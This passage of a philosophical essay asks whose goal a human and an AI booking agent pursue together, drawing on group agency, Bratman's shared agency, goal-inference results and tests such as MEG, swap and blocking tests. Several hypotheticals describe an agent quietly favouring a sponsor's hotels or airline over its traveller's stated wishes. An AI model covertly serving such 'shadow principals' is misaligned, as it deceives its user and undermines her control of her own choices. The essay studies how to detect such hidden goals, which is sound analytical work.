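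Defenders of the planner's claim can answer that a planner does more than a default. Suppose the agent has decided that a good holiday means time outdoors, and then finds that the mountain huts are full. A form would display an error message, but the agent looks for another track or a kayaking trip. The requirement it added guides what it does next, and anyone predicting the next booking needs to know about it. Time outdoors has become part of the team's "effective goal", in the sense used here, and it came from the agent.

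This answer is good but incomplete, because the requirement may last only as long as the booking. If another customer makes the same vague request next week, the agent may decide that a good holiday means a beach, and stick to that just as firmly. Time outdoors was then part of the team's goal for the first booking. It would be a general aim of the agent's only if the same preference kept recurring across customers and requests.

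Another objection is that a planner with a lot of control may use it entirely on the human's behalf. If the agent's favourite trip in the earlier calculation were always the one the traveller would have chosen, it would be worth 100 to her instead of 60, and her expected value would rise from 63.2 to 92. The agent would still decide in 72% of cases. Someone who only counted who made the decisions could not tell this agent from the earlier one, although this one serves her perfectly and the earlier one leaves her 28.8 worse off on average by choosing what it ranks highest. If we know who has real authority, we know who controls the result, but we also need to know how the planner uses that authority before we can say whose goal it serves.

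We already accept that one person can make a plan that serves another person's goal. A traveller's sister, who has known her for forty years, could choose the entire holiday and get it exactly right. The sister would have all the real authority, but the holiday would still be the traveller's idea of a good one. The sister is faithful because her choice depends on what the traveller is like, so she would have chosen something else if the traveller hated walking.

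The reply is that a planner can be faithful only to a preference that exists. The sister knows that the traveller gets bored on beaches, but an agent that has read one sentence has no such information. If the traveller has no preference between mountains and sea, the agent cannot decide which to book by being faithful to her. It could ask her, but she might then form a preference because of the question, like Dennett's diner with his beans. The planner's choice alone therefore settles some part of the goal.

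That much seems right, but it doesn't follow that this part of the goal belongs to the planner, because a human can adopt a goal that the planner came up with. Suppose the traveller sees the plan for Tasmania and likes it. She buys boots, tells her friends that she is going hiking and turns down a cheap offer from a beach hotel. Hiking in Tasmania is now her goal by any ordinary standard, even though she would never have thought of it herself. People often get goals from friends, teachers and magazines, and we still regard those goals as their own.

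But to adopt something in this way, she has to know what it is. The user in the FBI story accepted a faster connection but never learned how the agents would provide it, so her "Yes" did not make their method part of her goal. The planner's claim is therefore strongest for the parts of a plan that the human neither asked for nor understood, if the planner keeps pursuing them when circumstances change.

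The plan may also reflect the goals of parties other than the planner and the user. Most people don't build the agents they use, and Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may quietly put other parties' interests ahead of its user's. These "shadow principals", as they call them, include advertisers and the companies that provide the agent or the model. The user may believe that she alone controls the agent. Stocker and Lehr suggest that an ordinary commercial agent may influence the person it is supposed to serve.

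Suppose the second agent chose Queensland because a hotel chain had paid its developer to favour the chain's resorts. The model made the plan, but the preference for those resorts came from a deal between two companies. If the goal belongs to whoever settled the requirements, then this one belongs to the companies rather than the model. The traveller would see only a reasonable beach holiday within her budget, and she would need something like the swap test to discover the preference.

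## The view that the goal belongs to the team as a whole

The team view is about aims that the human and the AI pursue together although nobody wanted them. It doesn't cover a case where a hotel chain pays a developer to make the AI favour its resorts, because the chain wanted the traveller to stay in one, even if she never finds out that it did.

The idea comes from work on human groups. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company, a court or a state can be an agent in its own right, and that its beliefs and goals need not be a simple sum of its members'.

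### A conclusion that no member accepts

List (2021) says in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on the two together. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks many firms and states do too. Economists and political scientists explain what these bodies do by attributing goals to them, and if we can't explain something's behaviour without a property, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. By the same argument, the pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, even though the workers act together.

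The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses a case in the style of List and Pettit to argue that a firm's goal can be more than shorthand for what its managers want. Three colleagues at Chicago airport will take the train only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails a different one of these conditions and meets the other two, so each would vote against taking it. But every condition has two votes out of three. If the group votes on the conditions and follows the results, it takes the train, even though none of its members thinks it should.

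A person and an agent can't outvote each other, but they can each decide different questions. Suppose the traveller, who lives in Melbourne, has a meeting in Sydney at ten on the first Monday of every month. She gives her agent a rule: fly on Sunday night if the meeting is important and Monday's early flight is too likely to be late, and otherwise fly on Monday. She decides which meetings are important, and she marks them all as important. The agent decides whether the early flight is too likely to be late, and after checking the delay records it concludes that it is.

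She would have disagreed about the flight, which she has taken for years without trouble. If asked about the meetings, the agent would have noticed that she skipped four of the last ten and called them unimportant.

| | Is the meeting important? | Is Monday's flight too risky? | When to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, answering both | Yes | No | Monday |
| Agent, answering both | No | Yes | Monday |
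| The pair, one question each | Yes | Yes | Sunday |

The two answers and the rule that the pair uses are all reasonable. Yet she spends a Sunday night in a Sydney hotel every month, which neither party would have chosen.

A single Sunday-night arrival could be an accident. Getting her to Sydney by Sunday night looks more like the pair's goal if they keep doing it despite obstacles. For example, the agent books a train if the Sunday flights sell out, and if it books a Monday flight by mistake, it cancels the ticket and tries again. The goal should also respond to reasons, so the bookings should move to Monday if the early flight becomes reliable.

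In one pattern that fails this test, the agent offers hotels slightly better than the last one she accepted, and she accepts anything close to what she last paid. Within a year she has gone from a motel to four-star hotels. Then a conference fills the city and she has to spend a night in a motel. The next month the agent offers her something slightly better than the motel, and she takes it. The pair makes no effort to return to four-star hotels, so luxury was not its goal, even though its bookings had drifted that way.

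A defender of the human's claim can fairly object that the traveller wrote the rule, and that Sunday night is only a means to her goal of being on time. The case shows that the pair can have an intermediate aim that neither party endorses, but her goal still explains why the pair has that aim. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) accept a similar limit in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They argue that agency can emerge from the interaction of people, AI agents and their surroundings, but by agency they mean freedom to choose the means to a specified goal, not to set the goal.

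Another difficulty in the encyclopedia is that we need not attribute a mind to a group if we can explain its behaviour entirely through its members. Anyone who knows the traveller's rule and both answers can predict the Sunday flights without mentioning the pair. List's reply, applied here, is that the members' attitudes can determine the group's attitude without matching it. An observer who asked both parties which day they favoured would hear "Monday" twice and predict the wrong flight. How much we gain by attributing an aim to the pair therefore depends on how much of the arrangement we can see and where we draw its boundary.

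List's 2021 paper extends the theory to AI by treating group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. He expects technology to blur the line between the two. He doesn't discuss pairs like the traveller and her agent, but if agency can run on people or on circuits, there is no obvious reason why it couldn't run on a mixture. List does distinguish the people who make up a group from the designers of an AI system, who only influence what it does. On that distinction, the traveller is part of the team, while the company that built her agent influences it from outside.

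### Bratman's conditions for acting together

Nobody in the Sydney case intends the Sunday trips. Michael Bratman's account of acting together, by contrast, requires each partner to intend the shared activity. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a graduate student whose grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student belongs to a group agent with that goal but doesn't care about it at all, whereas someone who paints a house with a friend is committed to getting the house painted.

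Köhler relied on Bratman when he denied that a passenger and an automated car drive home together. Planners built on language models do much more than a car does, so Bratman's conditions are worth taking one at a time. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises the conditions for shared cooperative activity in Bratman's original paper as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, commitment to mutual support, and subplans that fit together.

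Mutual responsiveness is the condition that a current planner comes closest to meeting. If the traveller says that six in the morning is too early, the agent looks for a later flight, and if it reports that later flights cost twice as much, she may reconsider. But the adjustments also have to serve something the two are doing together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to one another to avoid colliding but aren't walking together. An agent's behaviour alone may not show whether it is adjusting to the traveller's intention or just to her latest message.

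An AI planner may only imitate commitment to a joint activity. Bratman describes two people who intend to travel to Boston together, each of whom will keep to the plan only if the other does. Perhaps the trip would be no fun alone, each needs the other's help to board the plane, or they have exchanged promises. An AI agent booking a traveller's trip to Washington also keeps working on it and stops if she cancels. Of the three reasons, needing help fits the agent best, since it can't pay without her card, but it wasn't looking forward to anything that her withdrawal would spoil. Her intention doesn't depend on the agent's either, because if it crashes, she'll use another and still go.

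Whether the two are committed to *mutual support* is open to dispute, partly because of what the human intends. Bratman's travellers help each other with the luggage because each intends the other to take part. Hoffman reports that Bratman requires only a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstance. Agents often help unprompted, for instance by explaining a visa form when asked only for a flight. The traveller helps too, by typing in a login code when the agent gets stuck. She does it because she wants her ticket, but this needn't disqualify her, since Bratman lets partners take part for different reasons. However, she must also intend that the two of them book the trip together, and like Köhler's passenger she probably just wants to get where she is going.

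The remaining condition is that subplans fit together. Two people don't share an intention to paint a house if one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. Each partner must also intend the plans to fit, rather than leave it to luck, and so be disposed to repair them if they conflict. An AI planner can do this if it can see the human's side of the plan. With access to her calendar, it can avoid a flight that lands two hours after her lift leaves the airport, and it can rebook if the lift changes. Without that access, their plans would fit only by luck. Computer scientists were working on this problem long before language models. Grosz and Kraus (1996) revised SharedPlans, a formal model of collaboration, partly because its first version did not adequately show how individual plans mesh with joint ones.

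*Acting with AI* (2026), which applies Bratman's account to the law of liability, is sceptical of this view. It describes agents as creating a "functional illusion" of shared activity because they adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of a long conversation, but it doesn't claim that the activity is really shared.

Bratman says his conditions are sufficient for acting together, not necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. So a planner that lacks intentions in his sense might still act together with someone. Anyone who claims that it does would have to explain what replaces those intentions, and training a model to be helpful may not be enough.

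### Teams defined by how well they work together

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (*Philosophies*, 2025) tries to do without such intentions. It argues that traditional theories are wrong to judge a group by the inner lives of its members rather than by how the group functions as a whole. On this account, a human and an AI form a collective agent if they meet three criteria.

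*Goal alignment* requires the AI to act consistently on human values across many situations, not just agree on the task at hand. *Functional complementarity* means that the human and the AI each contribute what the other lacks, as when an AI finds patterns in thousands of scans and a doctor understands the patient's circumstances. *Stable interactivity* means that the two stay reliably connected and keep recalibrating as conditions change. According to the paper, this connection is fragile and can fail if the AI receives data unlike anything in its training or if the human misreads its output.

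The criterion of goal alignment fits poorly with the team view, because if the human and the AI already share a goal, we could simply say that each of them has it. The Sunday flights were interesting because neither the human nor the AI wanted them.

The paper considers the objection that its approach would count too many things as part of a mind. A scholar may rely on Google and Wikipedia to write an article, but it would be absurd to say that their servers had become part of her mind. The paper replies that a component counts only if it is both inseparable from the way the system processes information and indispensable to it. This condition excludes Wikipedia, but it would also exclude most booking agents, since the traveller could switch to another one in an afternoon.

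Another objection is that humans and AI can't understand each other. For example, a judge may grasp what a defendant's remorse means, while an AI only processes information about it. The paper answers that human judges also infer remorse, often with biases, and that acting together doesn't require shared experience. Its example is a radiologist who learns where an AI tends to go wrong while the AI improves from her feedback. With language models, though, the human may do most of the learning because, as Miehling and colleagues note, these models adapt to a conversation without changing their internal parameters.

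The paper also describes a company whose AI has learned from biased records and scores some groups of applicants lower. The hiring committee gradually stops questioning the scores, and its decisions become more discriminatory than they would have been without the AI. The paper treats this effect as a property of the whole system, which seems right. But it isn't yet a goal, because in the example the committee and the AI never work around obstacles to keep those applicants out.

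In the paper's model, the human keeps control of the system's goals and can adjust the AI's behaviour. This protects the human, but it makes the AI much like Nyholm's supervised machines, which serve human goals.

### Agents inside agents

The traveller can still be an agent when the pair is treated as one. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, is about systems in which both the whole and its parts can usefully be described as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. To decide whether the whole is an agent, Kulveit asks whether Dennett's intentional stance helps to predict it, though he says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a collection of agents.

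Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that describes every level in the same terms, as game theory did for conflict and cooperation. He wants it to cover cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense, or has goals about them, as when a corporation tries to make its employees more loyal. The traveller might lose agency in a similar way. If she and her agent worked together so smoothly that she stopped making choices, she would become less purposeful even though the pair did not.

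No such theory exists yet, but a reviewer of the essay sketched what the reviewer called an extremely simplistic model. It counts a choice as intended if there are some beliefs, and some scores for the possible outcomes, that would make it the single best choice. Two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. If both toss, each can count as intending to, because a player who expects the other to exploit a fixed choice has reason to be unpredictable. The pair can't. Tossing two coins makes each of the four outcomes equally likely, so if the outcomes score a, b, c and d, the pair expects

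(a + b + c + d) / 4 ≤ max(a, b, c, d)

The pair would do at least as well by choosing the best outcome directly, so tossing both coins is never its single best choice. The model is therefore the reverse of the Sydney case, because each party has a purpose but the pair does not.

### One-off requests and disowned goals

The team view is hard to apply to the case of the ticket to Washington. The traveller made one request, the agent bought one ticket, and they did not interact again. By the standard of stable interactivity, they never formed a collective agent.

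Defenders can reply that joint activity may be brief, as in Bratman's example of two people who walk together for a moment. They can also propose testing for an effective goal by repeating the request with different fares and timetables. A single request could pass that test if it divided the questions as the Sydney rule does. But in the Washington case, the traveller's request and the agent's disregard for layovers fully explain the ticket, without a goal that belongs to the pair. The view is more plausible for standing arrangements, where the human's settings and the planner's judgements have time to combine.

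Another worry is that assigning a goal to the team gives everyone an excuse. The traveller can say that she never wanted to spend her Sundays in Sydney, and the developer can say that the agent only followed her rule. Human organisations already have this problem. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible.

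One reply is List's view that members can be responsible for what a group does if they carried it out, authorised it or designed the way the group works. The traveller wrote the rule and authorised the bookings, so she is responsible for them to some extent even if the aim belonged to the pair.

List would hold the group itself responsible for any responsibility its members don't bear individually, provided the group can make moral judgements, has the relevant information and controls its choices. A court can fine a ferry company, but a group made up of a traveller and her agent has no money except hers. For AI systems that don't meet the conditions, List suggests that someone else could take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that this transfer can plausibly fill the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the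 group responsible.

The excuse also weakens once the agent tells the traveller why she keeps waking up in Sydney, because she can then change the rule or judge the flights herself. If she decides to leave everything as it is, the Sunday nights become her aim as well as the pair's.

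## The view that the answer depends on the observer, and what tests can show

Three people might ask why the traveller spends a Sunday night in Sydney every month. Her employer, who pays for the hotel, wants to know whether she would accept a cheaper arrangement, so he asks what the traveller is trying to achieve. The agent's developer wants to know whether other customers will get the same cautious judgement about delays, so she examines the agent. The hotel's manager wants to know how many rooms to keep free on Sundays, and for that purpose can treat the traveller and her agent as one customer.

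On the fourth view, the other three can all be right, because the answer to whose goal it is depends on which system someone is describing and what they want to predict or explain.

### Four choices behind any answer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first adopting a frame of reference. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question through reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to act by collecting rewards. They use a standard definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. They argue that to apply any of these conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

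The observer has to choose a *boundary*. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which may be part of what acts and observes or just an object in her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. For the ticket to Washington, an observer could draw the boundary around the traveller, the agent or both, and also include the fare-comparison site. Suppose the site lists one airline first because of a sponsorship deal, and the agent tends to buy whatever comes first. If the site is outside the boundary, the agent has no favourite airline and would buy differently on another site, but if the site is inside, the system as a whole favours the sponsor.

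The observer also has to choose which variables to use when deciding what *caused* the action. If her causal model contains just the traveller's request and the ticket, only the request can explain the ticket, so the traveller looks like the sole source of the action. If she adds a variable for which agent the traveller used, the agent may turn out to be a source too. The result depends on the choice of variables, a point Abel and colleagues take from earlier research on finding agents in causal models.

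The answer also depends on what counts as a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20°". Anyone who wants to exclude it, or Dennett's lectern, needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones. They would also need that principle to determine whether an agent that always buys the ticket at the top of the page has the goal of buying the top ticket.

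Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adaptation. Suppose the airline cancels the traveller's flight and the agent books another. If any change in behaviour counts, the agent has adapted. But it may have followed a fixed rule, such as "if the airline cancels, book the next cheapest flight". In that case, an observer who counts only changes to the rule would say it hasn't adapted.

Abel and colleagues call the four choices arbitrary, but describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, once an observer has drawn the boundary and said what would count as a goal, the agent's behaviour determines whether it favours an airline. Some frames are also more useful than others. A model that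 leaves out the agent will give wrong predictions when the traveller switches to a new agent. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as one possible principle and trace it to Dennett's intentional stance.

Other researchers prefer to look for agency in the system itself. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) accepts that interpretations may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. It finds an approach called agent determinism more promising than the intentional stance, because agent determinism tries to explain how an action starts. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from outward behaviour is circular. The inference makes behaviour the criterion for agency, so a good mimic counts as an agent. The paper proposes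 starting with the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or mechanism can provide an objective measure. In their main example, a mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and each of these divides into narrower goals. Similarly, the traveller's agent could be aiming for the lowest fare, the lowest fare with a checked bag, or the lowest fare with a checked bag from a company that gives refunds. In an ordinary week one ticket might satisfy all three. An observer can look for a week in which the three goals would lead to different tickets, but there will always be a more detailed goal that she hasn't tested.

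In some surroundings, an agent's behavior doesn't show what goal it has, if any. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like a mouse wandering at random. If only one airline flies to Washington that day, the agent will buy that airline's ticket whatever its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and did no better than chance. They suggest that a system can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a simple detector to recognise it. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were very simple and the detector used only their weights, not their activity as they ran.

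Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the framework someone has used to model it. They accept that such measurements can still be useful in suitable settings if people state their assumptions. This position is more modest than their title suggests, and it is compatible with using the tests below.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

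A mathematical result makes the problem look worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that watches a person in order to learn what she wants. What she does depends on two things that the program can't see. One is a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them. The other is what they call a planner, *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Since "planner" already means the AI model here, "planning rule" is a clearer name for *p*. Her behaviour in every possible situation, π, is the result of applying the rule to the reward:

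p(R) = π

The program is given the behaviour π and must infer the planning rule *p* and the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planning rule connects the two. The proof is short because the rule can be "do π, whatever the reward". Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Their result is about people, but it applies equally to an agent that buys the cheapest ticket on the first page of search results and never looks at the second. Each row of this table gives a planning rule and a goal that together produce exactly those purchases.

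| Planning rule | Goal |
|---|---|
| Look for the best ticket, but only on the first page | The lowest fare |
| Make these purchases whatever the goal is | None |
| Always take the best available action | To make exactly these purchases |
| Always take the worst available action | To avoid making exactly these purchases |
| Do what the rule in the top row would do for the opposite goal | The highest fare |

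Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what it would do in every situation.

They illustrate the last row with a poker player called Alice. She has a strong hand, but her opponent Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win it. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. These goals are opposites on this hand, yet both lead her to call. We could try to tell them apart by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting people this way already involves many assumptions about how they turn wants into actions.

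Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, is the usual way to reject contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann find that it doesn't favour the top row of the table, even though most people would say that row is obviously right and the others are contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation.

Applying the planning rule to the goal produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The second row only describes the behaviour and adds "whatever the goal is", so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The third and fourth rows are only slightly longer.

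The sensible row probably takes longer to write because it has to include information that the behaviour doesn't contain, namely that ignoring the second page is a shortcoming and not a preference. A person has hundreds of biases that vary from one situation to another, so there would be far more to specify. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible row is longer but don't prove it. They do show that the last row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the rule and the goal. So even if simplicity could eliminate the other rows, we couldn't use it to determine whether the agent wants low fares or high ones. This all assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer was a single character.

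People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we didn't learn them from observation alone.

Someone studying a human-AI team has an advantage over someone watching Alice, because the traveller has written down her objective and an experimenter can change it and see what happens. Taking her words as evidence of a goal is still a normative assumption, but a mild one that few people would reject.

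### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we could predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

A system can pursue a goal badly, so they don't compare it only with a perfect agent. They imagine a family of agents that all pursue the goal with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. The randomness, or "entropy", keeps other assumptions about the agents to a minimum. The score comes from whichever member of the family best predicts the real system:

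MEG(π, U) = max over q in Q(U) of E[ Σ ( log q(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's behaviour, U is the proposed goal and Q(U) is the family of imaginary agents. D is a decision, Pa is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The first logarithm is higher when the imaginary agent gives a higher probability to what the system does. The second is the score for random guessing. The formula sums the difference between the two over all decisions and averages the result (E) over the situations the system meets.

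With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and a single choice between two options scores from 0 to 1. In their example, a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 1. If the stakes are the same in every choice, the score depends only on f, the share of choices that fit the goal:

score = 1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

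Now suppose the traveller always asks for the cheapest ticket and her agent favours one airline. She makes 100 bookings, each a choice between two tickets, with the same amount at stake each time. In 60 of them the favoured airline is also the cheaper, and the team always buys its ticket. In the other 40 a rival is cheaper, and the team buys its ticket only 10 times.

| Bookings | Fit to "lowest fare" | Score | Fit to "favoured airline" | Score |
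|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70% | 0.12 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| The 60 where they agree | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |
| The 40 where they conflict | 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% | 0.19 bits |

The airline's objective predicts the purchases much better than the traveller's does, although 70% of her tickets were the cheapest available. Only bookings where the two objectives conflict can distinguish them, so the 60 bookings where they agreed would not have shown this, even if there had been 6,000 of them.

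The scores in the bottom row are equal because MEG is as high when a system works against a goal as when it pursues it, since either makes behaviour predictable. If we know that the team rejects the cheaper ticket three times in four, we can predict its choices as well as if we know that it picks the airline three times in four. MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the score negative when a system does worse at a goal than chance. "Lowest fare" would then score −0.19 on the conflicts.

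A goal that values both the low fare and the airline, with slightly more weight on the airline, predicts the bookings better than either goal alone. It can score up to 0.68 bits on all 100 bookings. It predicts the 60 agreed choices almost perfectly and gives three-to-one odds that the airline is chosen in the other 40. By this standard, the team's effective goal combines the low fare the traveller asked for with a preference for the airline, which she never mentioned.

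The result depends on which goals the observer tries. If she had tried only the two pure goals, she would have missed the mixture. The result also depends on which variables she lets a goal refer to. As MacDermott and colleagues note, any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is the third row of the earlier table. They avoid this by letting goals refer to outcomes, such as the fare and the airline, but not to the system's own actions.

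The scores also depend on the mix of situations. If the airline and the fare agreed in 90 bookings and conflicted in only 10, and the team behaved as before in each kind, the scores would rise to 0.62 bits for the fare and 0.83 for the airline, even though neither the agent nor the traveller had changed.

Easy goals score low because a system could achieve them by luck. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where a program had to reach a target area while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, even the best possible behaviour scored lower. The program went to the nearest part of the target, so a goal that named only those squares predicted its route better than the official goal did. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about ever narrower goals. "Get her to Washington" fits nearly every ticket the agent could buy, so it predicts little.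 A narrower goal is worth proposing only if it improves the predictions.

### Changing the objective and the planner separately

We can use MEG to find which goal fits the team's behaviour, but not who introduced that goal. The swap test addresses that question. Suppose the traveller asks two planners, A and B, for the cheapest flight to Washington and then for the fastest. For the first request, both find the same fare, but the journeys differ in length.

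| Hours of travel | Planner A | Planner B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheapest" | 30 | 22 | 26 |
| "Fastest" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 21 | 23 |

The overall average is 23 hours. The average for each objective (row) is 3 hours above or below that, and the average for each planner (column) is 2 hours above or below it. If the two effects added up, planner A's cheapest flight would take 23 + 3 + 2 = 28 hours. It takes 30, and the other three journeys also differ from their predicted lengths by 2 hours. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction, which here means that the planner's effect depends on the objective.

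The usual way to compare these effects is to square them, which gives 9 for the objective, 4 for the planner and 4 for the interaction, for a total of 17. So 53% of the variation in travel time comes from the objective, and 23.5% each from the planner and the interaction.

The traveller's choice of planner makes no difference when she asks for the fastest flight, but it changes the journey by eight hours when she asks for the cheapest. The planner matters where the objective leaves the choice of flight open. A defender of the human's claim can point to the bottom row of journeys and a defender of the planner's claim to the top row, and each will be right about that row.

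These percentages depend heavily on both what the tester measures and which objectives the tester compares. Suppose both planners pay $900 for the cheapest ticket and $1,500 for the fastest. If the tester records the fare instead of the hours, the objective accounts for all the variation and the planner for none. If the tester replaces "fastest" with "most legroom", which also doesn't specify travel time, the planners might again take 30 and 22 hours. The planner would then account for 100% of the variation in travel time. If A and B were versions of the same model with the same lean, swapping them would not reveal that lean. The percentages describe the four journeys and are not fixed shares of control over the traveller's bookings.

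With only one journey in each cell, the tester also can't tell an interaction from luck. A real language model may give different answers to the same request, so she would need to repeat each combination several times.

The swap test rules out one of the contrived explanations, that the agent makes the same purchases whatever the goal, because changing the objective changes what it buys. A critic could reply that the traveller's words are just another part of the agent's surroundings, like the weather, and that the agent responds to them in a fixed way. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would then arise again for the agent's behaviour across all possible requests. This reply is coherent, but accepting it means treating "find me the fastest flight" as no evidence that anyone wants a fast flight.

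### Blocking the favoured means

The swap test can show that an agent brings in a preference for one airline without showing whether this is a goal or a habit. Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive, for example by feeding the rat until it is full. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that the rat should stop pressing if it was doing so to get food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), animals with extensive training often carry on.

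The latter describes another sign of a goal: the animal changes its behaviour when the link between the action and the outcome changes. The blocking test uses this sign. The tester removes the planner's usual way of getting some feature, then checks whether the planner finds another way to get it.

Suppose an agent keeps choosing one airline, whose flights stop in Singapore and earn loyalty points. A tester removes the airline from the search results. If the agent then buys the first flight listed, it probably chose the airline only out of habit. If it goes to the airline's own website, that suggests it is aiming for the airline itself. Choosing a partner airline that earns the same points would suggest that it wants the points, and choosing a rival that stops in Singapore would suggest that it wants the stop.

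The tester can check whether the booking agent is after the points by making them worthless. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to do this with an agent that has learned from rewards. The tester can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. For example, the tester might tell the booking agent that the loyalty scheme has closed. If it still pays extra for the partner airline, either it wasn't after the points or it is continuing a habit it formed when they had value.

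Neither result proves what process produced the behavior. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both. A system can also pass the rat's test without planning, for example by storing a forecast of where each action usually leads and choosing differently once the outcome loses its value. *Predictive representations* points out that the early experiments changed only the rewards, so this mechanism could explain their results as well as planning could. Such a system would have more trouble with a blocked route, because its stored forecast would still include that route.

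The agent has an effective goal as long as it keeps finding its way back to the airline, whatever the mechanism. The mechanism matters more to people who think a goal has to be something in a mind, and the blocking test won't settle their disagreement.

An agent may also fail the test for reasons unrelated to its goals. If it can't open the airline's website, it can't show that it would have gone there. The tester has to leave another route the agent can use, and decide how difficult or expensive to make it. An agent might pay $20 to stay with its airline but not $200, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as a weak goal or only a slight preference. The tester also decides which feature to look for. If she never thinks of loyalty points, she may conclude that the agent switches between airlines at random.

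### A different aim or a failed attempt

A machine that acts for a person may fail them because it has different goals or because it isn't capable enough. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures these two causes separately. In one example, two passengers' driverless cars must choose between a motorway and a scenic coast road. A car may take the motorway against its passenger's wishes because it values speed more than the passenger does, or it may take the wrong road because it can't work out which is best.

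*Alignment*, in their sense, is how similar the machine's preferences are to the person's. To calculate it, they put both sets of preferences on a common scale, so that only the pattern matters, and measure the distance between them:

alignment = 1 − ½ × distance

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. *Capability* is how much of what it could have achieved, by its own preferences, the machine manages to get. For one agent choosing among tickets, that is

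capability = (value obtained − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

Suppose the traveller has three tickets to choose from, and two agents, C and D, each buy her the second.

| Ticket | Worth to the traveller | Worth to agent C | Worth to agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stop | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Favoured airline | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Overnight wait | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C bought the ticket it values most, so its capability is 1, but its alignment with the traveller is 0.5. D has exactly her preferences, so its alignment is 1, but it missed the best ticket, so its capability is 0.5. Both get her the same ticket, but to serve her better, C needs different preferences and D needs to search better. Sourbut and colleagues prove that alignment and capability can vary independently, so we can't infer one from the other.

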